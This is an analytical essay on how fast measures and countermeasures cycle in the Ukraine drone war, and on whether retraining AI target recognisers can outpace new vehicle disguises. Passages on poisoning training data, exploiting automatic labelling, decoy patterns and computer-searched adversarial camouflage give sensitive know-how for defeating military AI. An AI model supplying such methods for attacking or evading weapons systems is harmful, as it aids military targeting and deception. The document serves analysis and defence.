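An interceptor costs $1,000 to $5,000, while Molloy puts a Russian Shahed at $35,000 or more. But crews need radar to find the target in darkness or fog, and an interceptor built to catch a Shahed can't catch a slow reconnaissance drone. One Ukrainian brigade says interceptors now account for one in three Russian aerial targets destroyed, though it specialises in interception and so isn't a neutral source. Russia has developed interceptors too.

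Russia can offset a large improvement in Ukraine's defences by launching more drones. Kasapoğlu reports in *Ukraine's Drone War* that Russia launched more than 8,000 Shahed-type drones and decoys in May 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. Molloy gives an interception rate of 92 percent for that month, which would leave about 640 that weren't intercepted. Ukraine would have missed the same number in May 2025 if it had intercepted 84 percent of the roughly 4,000 launched that month.

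The table separates the first appearance of each answer from its wide use. Most of the dates are approximate.

| Measure | Answer | First appearance of answer | Wide use of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shells, by December 2022 | Satellite jamming | By early 2023 | By August 2023 |
| JDAM bombs, February 2023 | Satellite jamming | Within weeks | Summer 2023 |
| Radio-controlled attack drones | Jammers on vehicles and in trenches | 2022–23 | By 2024 |
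| Jamming of drones' radio links | Optical fibre | Prototype in 2022, combat in March 2024 | About 2025 |
| Jamming of drones' radio links | Terminal guidance | By 2024 | Still limited in mid-2026 |
| Reconnaissance and Shahed drones | Interceptor drones | February 2024 | 2025–26 |
| Optical-fibre drones, March 2024 | Nets and shotguns | Soon afterwards | From 2025, with large gaps |

Russia could use existing jammers against a new bomb within weeks. Countermeasures that required a new part in every drone, or a new drone, took a year or more to come into wide use after their first success in combat.

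In February 2026 Ukraine managed to restrict Russia's use of the Starlink satellite network on long-range drones, according to Zagorodnyuk (2026) in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*. This countermeasure needed no new equipment at the front. A restriction of this kind can simultaneously affect every drone that uses the service, but it is available only to a side that can influence the company running the network.

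### How long a cycle takes

Analysts' published estimates of the length of a cycle don't all measure the same thing. Samuel Bendett of the research organisation CNA surveyed both sides' technology in the summer of 2025. According to CEPA, he concluded that they developed new drones and defences every two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko said at about the same time that a cycle typically took a few months and occasionally a few weeks. Their estimates may not be independent, because the two have written together about drones in Ukraine, in Modern War Institute's *Autonomy Papers 2* (2026).

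| Source | Estimate | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patt | 2 weeks | How long a new weapon works at its best | Watling's research |
| Patt | 3 months | How long a radio lasts before it needs changing | Watling's research |
| Bendett | 2 weeks to 3 months | Development of new drones and defences | Survey of both sides' technology |
| Kirichenko | A few months, sometimes weeks | Measure and countermeasure | Reporting on the war |
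| Molloy | 1 week to 3 months | New solutions and major modifications | Interviews and published sources |
| Molloy | 4 to 6 weeks | Major changes to long-range drones | Interviews and published sources |

The figure for radios is especially uncertain, because Patt told Defense One that they lasted only about three weeks. All the estimates are summaries by people who follow the war closely, not averages from a list of dated changes. They also mostly describe how quickly engineers produce something new. One of Molloy's interviewees said a drone often reaches its unit six months after the army orders it, so technicians there have to rebuild it before use.

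In one cycle that CEPA describes, Russian vehicles began to attack in October 2025 under thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones. In early November they broke through around Pokrovsk. Ukraine then fitted thermal cameras to many more drones. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day on 1 and 2 December and fell to four by the end of the year.

That suggests a cycle of two or three months, if the cameras caused the fall. They may account for only part of it, because thick fog also weakens thermal cameras and attacks often slow after heavy losses. Ukraine could move this quickly partly because thermal cameras were already on the market and its engineers only had to fit them to drones.

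### Shorter cycles or better reporting

The estimates provide little evidence that cycles have become much shorter. The upper figure was three months in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The lower figure fell from two weeks to one week, but this could easily have happened even if nothing had changed at the front. A researcher who interviews dozens of people is more likely to hear about an unusually fast case than an analyst who gives a single overall judgement. Journalists also have more reason to write about a fix that took a week than one that took a year.

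Soldiers may see changes more often even if each one takes as long to develop as before. Molloy counts seven Ukrainian drone makers in 2022 and more than 500 in 2025. If every company needed twelve weeks to produce an improvement, seven companies would together produce one about every twelve days. Five hundred would produce about six a day for the enemy to deal with.

A better test would follow one kind of change over several years. For example, researchers could record when pilots first used each new control frequency, when a jammer first blocked it, and when half the vehicles in a sector carried such a jammer. Both armies probably have much of this information. Until researchers have it too, growth in the number of companies explains why the war seems to have sped up at least as well as shorter cycles do.

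### Aircraft, ships and submarines

Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, argues that drones are more than a poor country's substitute for an air force. He says that control of the sky at high altitude no longer gives control near the ground, and that Iran's drones have also caused trouble for the United States and the Gulf states. Expensive equipment was also countered quickly in Ukraine. Excalibur shells cost about $100,000 each, and the JDAM kits came from the world's richest military.

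But American forces might keep such weapons working longer. They could attack the jammers from the air more easily than Ukraine could, and their aircraft can pass encrypted GPS data to a bomb before releasing it. It is unclear whether Ukraine's older jets could do this.

Aircraft change much more slowly than the weapons they carry. Patt complains that a new block of software for the F-35 can take years to plan, test and deliver. The delay is partly deliberate, because a software mistake can kill a fighter pilot but usually costs a few hundred dollars in a small drone.

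At sea, Ukraine has held an advantage for years. Its first publicly reported attack with drone boats damaged at least two Russian ships at Sevastopol on 29 October 2022. Three weeks later it struck Novorossiysk, 420 nautical miles from Odesa. Kasapoğlu writes that by 2026 Ukraine had destroyed or damaged about 30 percent of the naval forces centred on the Black Sea Fleet, and that the Russian navy still couldn't move freely.

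Russia found partial countermeasures to Ukraine's drone boats, such as hunting them with helicopters. Ukraine then put anti-aircraft missiles on some boats, which reportedly shot down several helicopters around the start of 2025 and two fighter jets that May. Ukraine changed the boats every few months, faster than Russia could redesign or replace its warships.

Geography helped Ukraine, because the Black Sea is only about 630 nautical miles across at its widest and a boat travelling at 30 knots can get from Odesa to Sevastopol in about five hours. In the Pacific, the boats would have to travel much further and search a far larger area.

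Russian submarines still operate in the Black Sea and can launch cruise missiles from there. In December 2025 Ukraine said that an underwater drone had hit one in port at Novorossiysk, but small drones with cameras and radio links are poorly suited to finding submarines underwater at sea.

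## Whether retraining can outpace new disguises

Both armies in Ukraine took a year or more to field fibre-optic drones in large numbers, partly because every drone needed its own spool of cable. Updating a target recogniser that has been fooled by a new disguise could be faster, because engineers may only need to send out a retrained model. Whether this keeps them ahead of the enemy depends on how long the model takes to prepare and how often the enemy can change its disguise.

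### One update, step by step

If trucks in a new paint scheme start driving past Ukrainian drones and the software flags few of them, it gives no warning that it is missing the rest. Todd Humphreys, quoted by the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, says an AI shown a striped truck "may not realize what it is looking at". A person has to discover the problem, whether an operator who spots the truck on the screen, someone checking old video, or someone who sees a photograph posted online.

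The model on the drone doesn't correct itself in flight, so people still have to modify and retrain it for new conditions, as the Institute for the Study of War notes. They start by collecting and labelling pictures of the painted trucks. If labelling takes 30 seconds a picture, ten people can label 10,000 pictures in about a working day. Finding 10,000 useful pictures is harder because, although a camera may film 30 frames a second, neighbouring frames are almost identical.

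Retraining can be very quick. The earlier estimate of six days on one H100 chip was for training a network from scratch on 5 million frames. To update an existing network, engineers might train it on 10,000 new pictures and 90,000 old ones, going through the full set 20 times. On the same assumptions, this would take one chip 33 minutes.

Engineers then have to test the new model on pictures it hasn't seen. According to CSIS, Avengers, a Ukrainian defence ministry team that analyses drone footage, keeps a separate set of pictures for this. For a particular Russian tank, the set includes pictures of it in different colours, camouflaged, hidden in bushes or fitted with anti-drone nets. Engineers also need to check for false alarms. To be 95 percent confident that the model flags fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000, they would need to test it on about 3,000 different civilian vehicles without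 a mistake.

Finally, the new model has to reach the weapons. This is easy for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that uses AI to recognise drones and missiles by their sound. According to CSIS, its team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone, and then updates all the stations remotely. Attack drones are probably harder to update, because many are in boxes or on their way to a unit.

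Published figures for how long it takes to update the image recogniser on a Ukrainian drone are hard to find. The most detailed figures come from the US Navy, whose underwater drones use similar software to find mines. Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs* says the company helped cut retraining from 12 months to six days, and delivery to the drones from six months to six days.

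Military Embedded Systems quotes an official named Beck, speaking for the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Beck said the time needed to update one underwater drone's software had fallen from six months to one or two weeks, and to six days in an exercise with Australia. The two accounts probably describe the same effort, although their starting figures differ.

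| Step | Reported time | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the change | None found | |
| Collect examples | About a week | Zvook, for the sound of a new drone |
| Retrain | 6 days | US Navy mine-hunting drones |
| Test | No separate figure | |
| Send to weapons | 6 days | US Navy mine-hunting drones |

The Navy's times add up to 12 days if the steps run in sequence, but the table leaves out the time it takes to notice that the model is failing. In 2026 the Navy signed a $99.7 million deal with Domino to speed up mine recognition in the Strait of Hormuz. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* quotes the company's chief executive as saying that drones trained on Russian mines could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. This forecast comes from the company selling the system, and it concerns mines, which can't change their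 appearance in response once they are in the water.

### The footage behind the models

Ukraine has far more video than anyone can label. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers feeds from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected 2 million hours since 2022. The defence ministry's 5 million labelled frames would make only about 46 hours of video at 30 frames a second, but they are much more useful than 46 hours of continuous footage because they come from tens of thousands of flights.

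The ministry now lets companies train on those frames through a platform called Avengers Labs. The resulting detection system processes more than 100,000 video streams a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Partner countries can also apply, and Britain signed an access agreement on 24 August 2026, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*.

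Developers never receive the footage. They submit their code, and the training takes place on the ministry's platform, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. Keeping the footage there makes it harder for Russia to find out which disguises are missing from it.

A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, opened in January 2026, built on software from the American company Palantir (Hubina, 2026, *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data*). More than 100 companies use it, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. It offers ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, especially Shaheds, so it probably helps interceptors more than it helps drones that attack trucks.

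Private firms also sell such data. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a company in Virginia, offered approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries more than 500,000 hours of labelled drone footage from Ukraine. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, told DefenseScoop that real footage includes weather, terrain and surprises that a simulation can't reproduce (*Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’*, 2026). Kant didn't say where the footage came from.

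A huge archive may contain no examples of a new disguise. The first photographs of striped Russian trucks appeared about two weeks before Kant's announcement, so the collection probably has few of them, if any. The Avengers team had a similar problem in 2022. It had trained its first models on footage from fixed roadside cameras, which became much less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which vehicles appeared at different sizes and angles.

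Recent local footage may help more than a larger archive. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told Breaking Defense (2025) that Ukrainians often retrain open-source models for one sector of the front and one type of drone. A disguise that works in one sector may fail in another, but engineers have more models to test and update. Russia also has fresh data, and CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that companies serving both civilian and military customers continuously retrain their models.

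### A simple race

An invented model shows how the two sides' speeds interact. The hider changes its pattern every D days, and the finder needs R days to retrain. The software detects 80 percent of vehicles when it is up to date and 20 percent when the pattern fools it. If R is smaller than D:

average detection = 80% − 60% × (R ÷ D)

If the hider changes the pattern every 30 days and retraining takes ten, the software is fooled for ten days and up to date for twenty, so it detects 60 percent on average. If retraining takes at least as long as the hider keeps each pattern (R ≥ D), the pattern has changed again by the time each new model is ready, and detection stays at 20 percent.

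| Days between new patterns (D) | Days to retrain (R) | Average detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 60% |
| 30 | 3 | 74% |
| 9 | 3 | 60% |
| 7 | 10 | 20% |

Cutting retraining from ten days to three raises detection by 14 percentage points, but the hider can cancel the gain by changing its pattern every nine days instead of every 30. Each pattern then works for three days instead of ten, and neither side does better overall. The result was the same for the two armies that both halved their cycles.

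Changing disguises more often keeps more of the hider's trucks out of service. Newdick observed that the Russians had put white paint over the trucks' dark green, a very cheap disguise. But if each repainting takes a truck off the road for one day, repainting every 30 days reduces the fleet's carrying capacity by about 3 percent. Repainting every nine days reduces it by 11 percent, and every seven days by 14 percent.

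### Old patterns and slow painters

In the model, every pattern is new to the software. Suppose instead that the hider rotates four patterns, using each for seven days, and the finder needs ten days to learn each one. During the first four weeks, the hider switches patterns before the finder has learned the current one. After that, the finder has already learned each pattern by the time it returns, and detection rises from 20 to 80 percent for as long as the hider keeps reusing the same four.

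The hider also can't repaint a whole fleet at once. If workshops treat 400 of 4,000 trucks a week, as in the earlier truck example, the job takes 70 days. If the finder retrains its model within ten days of the first truck being painted, only about 570 trucks will have the new paint by then. An average of 7 percent of the fleet is painted over those ten days, so average detection falls only from 80 to about 76 percent. Detection then recovers, and the remaining 60 days of painting don't help the hider.

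That calculation favours the finder, because it assumes that the first few painted trucks provide enough pictures. Suppose drones pass 50 trucks a day and take 20 useful pictures of each, and engineers need 2,000 pictures of painted trucks. Collecting them takes four days if half the trucks are painted, but 40 days if only 5 percent are. A rare disguise can therefore last much longer, though it protects few trucks.

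Analysts may also be looking in the wrong recordings. If they review only what the software flagged, and it flags one painted truck in five, those times grow to 20 and 200 days. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian system for live drone video ranks feeds with a lot of activity above those showing fairly empty fields. That saves analysts' time, but a road full of undetected trucks could look empty. Having people watch a random sample of quiet footage would reduce the risk.

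The hider can make up for slow workshops by preparing in secret. Crews could paint trucks under covers over several weeks and uncover them all one morning. The finder would then face a fully disguised fleet for the whole ten days. This would do little for supply runs that continue all year but could be very valuable at the start of an offensive.

The finder can also prepare in advance by using synthetic pictures. In 2018 Jonathan Tremblay and colleagues at Nvidia trained a car detector on computer-generated scenes. They gave the objects random, often unrealistic surfaces so that the network would rely on features that stayed the same, such as shape. After further training on real pictures, the detector did better than one trained on real pictures alone. Engineers could train a detector in the same way on thousands of computer-generated trucks with odd paint, before the enemy uses such disguises.

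If such training raised detection of an unfamiliar pattern from 20 to 50 percent, the average would rise from 60 to 70 percent in the 30-day case and from 20 to 50 percent in the seven-day case. The seven-day gain is much bigger than the finder would get from retraining in eight days instead of ten. Nvidia's test used ordinary cars on roads, so the size of the effect on a battlefield is a guess.

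Retraining helps much less when a military truck looks like a civilian one. If nothing visible separates the two, a model that flags the military trucks will also flag the civilian ones, however many pictures the engineers collect.

### Jammers that learn

Aircraft crews faced a similar problem with radar long before drones carried target recognisers. A military aircraft carries a library of known radar signals. Its receiver measures a signal's frequency, pulse length and the gaps between pulses, then checks the library for a match. A match identifies the radar for the crew and helps determine how the jammer responds. If there is no match, specialists usually have to study a recording of the signal, work out a response, test it and load a new file.

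In early 2022, American F-35s flying near Ukraine detected a radar that intelligence had identified as part of a Russian-made SA-20 missile system, but the aircraft's software didn't recognise it. Their wing commander, Colonel Craig Andrle, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the radar may have been using a mode reserved for wartime. Like the trucks under covers, such a mode is hard to prepare for, because an enemy can't add a signal to its library before detecting it. In 2016 Arati Prabhakar, then director of DARPA, said that devising a response to an unfamiliar radar could take weeks, months or even years.

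Cognitive electronic warfare tries to develop countermeasures during the mission, using software that learns from the signals around it. DARPA began Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare in 2010 to counter adaptive radio networks, and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures in 2012 to counter unfamiliar radars. Both of these early programmes aimed to replace slow laboratory work with adaptation on the battlefield. The software describes the unknown signal, tries a form of jamming, measures how the other side's equipment reacts and adjusts the next attempt.

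Suppose a jammer has 20 techniques, only one of which works, and needs two seconds to judge each. If it tries them in random order, it takes 21 seconds on average to find the one that works. An aircraft at 900 kilometres an hour covers about five kilometres in that time. Such a delay is dangerous near a missile battery but far better than waiting months.

A jammer can quickly learn whether its jamming works because it often gets immediate feedback. If a radar loses its target, it may start searching again, and the jammer's receiver can detect the change. A drone that flies past a painted truck gets no such feedback. But a radar crew could mislead the jammer by pretending to lose the target while another radar or a camera keeps tracking it.

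Public descriptions of recent systems rarely make clear whether the software learns in combat or chooses among responses engineers have already written. The German-made Vector reconnaissance drone, which Ukraine uses in large numbers, scans for interference and switches to another frequency when jamming blocks the first. This is useful, but the radio doesn't have to learn anything new to do it. In a 2025 American test of a jamming pod called Angry Kitten, engineers aboard a transport aircraft reprogrammed the pod in flight, which greatly shortened the update cycle, though people still did much of the thinking.

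Aegis controls radars and missiles on many American warships. Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* says that machine learning and automated tests have cut the time needed to adapt it to new threats from months to days or even hours. The company sells Aegis and gives no test results to support those times, so they are better evidence of its goals than of what crews can rely on.

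### Learning the wrong lesson

When an army retrains its AI on battlefield data, some of that data comes from the enemy. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, lists poisoning training data, stealing models and deceiving sensors among the ways to attack military AI. She warns that foreign interference can be hard to tell from an ordinary system failure.

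In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues at New York University poisoned a training set by adding pictures of stop signs with a small sticker and labelling them as speed-limit signs. A network trained on it read ordinary signs well but took stop signs with the sticker for speed-limit signs. Some of the damage remained after they retrained the network to read Swedish signs.

Gu's team controlled the labels as well as the pictures. An enemy on a battlefield usually controls only what the camera films, so to corrupt the labels it would need to get into the training system or mislead the people doing the labelling. Automatic labelling could corrupt them without either step. If engineers save time by letting the old model label new video, it will mark the painted trucks it misses as background, and the next model will learn to ignore them.

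An enemy can also exploit correct labels. Suppose Russia lets Ukraine learn that black and white stripes mark a truck, then puts striped sheets on frames beside the road. A model that relies too heavily on the stripes would flag the sheets, and each one would cost far less than the drone that attacks it. Training the model on striped objects that aren't trucks would help, but someone would have to think of including them.

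New training can also erase old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. As it learned the new sums, it rapidly lost the old ones, because both depended on the same adjustable weights.

Forgetting could make a retrained target recogniser worse overall, even if it gets better at spotting the new disguise. Suppose 80 percent of trucks are still plain, and the software detects 70 percent of those but only 20 percent of the painted ones, or 60 percent of all trucks. Hurried retraining raises the rate for painted trucks to 80 percent but lowers it for plain ones to 50 percent, so the new model finds only 56 percent of all trucks. Engineers can usually limit forgetting by mixing old pictures with the new, as in the 33-minute example, though small networks on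 cheap chips may have less capacity to learn from both.

Testing catches such mistakes, but it adds to R. Without it, a faulty update can reach every weapon at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An army could send a new model to a tenth of its drones first and compare their results with those of the rest, much as Morse and Kimball advised using old and new tactics side by side.

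### Disguises designed by computer

The hider can also use AI to search for a pattern that fools the recogniser. With a working copy of the enemy's software, a computer that checks 100 simulated pictures a second could test a pattern from 1,000 angles and distances in ten seconds, and more than 8,000 patterns in a day. People would need to paint only the best few for outdoor trials.

Ukraine has reportedly used captured equipment in a similar way to hide its drones' radio signals. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a republished France 24 article, cites Russian military bloggers who say Ukrainians obtained Russian drone detectors, studied them and adapted the Hornet drone to exploit the detectors' blind spots. One blogger also said the Hornet hides its control signal among civilian wifi traffic. The bloggers were criticising their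 own side's equipment, which makes the story more believable, but they don't appear to have had direct evidence from Ukraine.

Doing this with a target recogniser requires a recent copy of its software. If Russia needs two weeks to recover it from a wreck and Ukraine updates it every ten days, Russian designers will always be testing against an old version. An old version may still be good enough, since some patterns designed against several detectors have also fooled others at short range. The finder's engineers can use adversarial training on their own newest model, but they have to protect against many patterns, and the hider needs only one that works.

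Another approach is to give the enemy's engineers less to learn from. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that Australia can't match China's or America's spending on AI and should concentrate on undermining an enemy's AI. One of its proposals, "Data Deserts", is meant to exploit AI's dependence on data. For trucks, this would favour keeping the best disguises out of sight until they were needed. But the hider would then have little evidence that the disguises worked against real drones.

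### Where the delay moves

Russia's changes to its Shahed drones suggest that, outside the invented model, a defender can learn to detect new types much faster than an attacker can change its machines. A speaker at a CSIS event, *Adapting Under Fire*, said Russia had changed the drones' surface, materials and colour to make them harder to detect, and had also added more antennas and developed a jet-powered version. Together these changes took a few years, while Zvook's team needs about a week to learn the sound of a new type.

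Hundreds of Russian drones and decoys got past Ukraine's defences in May 2026. After one update, microphones everywhere can recognise a new type of drone, but the defender still has to send an interceptor or fire a gun at each one. Faster recognition helps little if the defender has run out of interceptors or ammunition.

Paint is much easier to change than an aircraft, so the finder's lead over painted trucks should be smaller. The finder probably still leads when the hider repaints a large fleet gradually, because the finder can copy one new model onto thousands of drones while the hider has to treat every truck. The hider does better with disguises that crews can change in minutes, such as printed covers, or when it needs protection for only a week or two. In those cases, faster retraining would reduce how long each disguise works, but a new disguise would still work at first.

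Adapting also takes longer if a disguise forces the side looking for targets to add thermal cameras to its drones. At a hypothetical $200 per camera, equipping the roughly 3,300 Hornets that Ukraine used each month over the summer would cost $660,000 a month. The factory would also have to install the cameras before the new software could use them.
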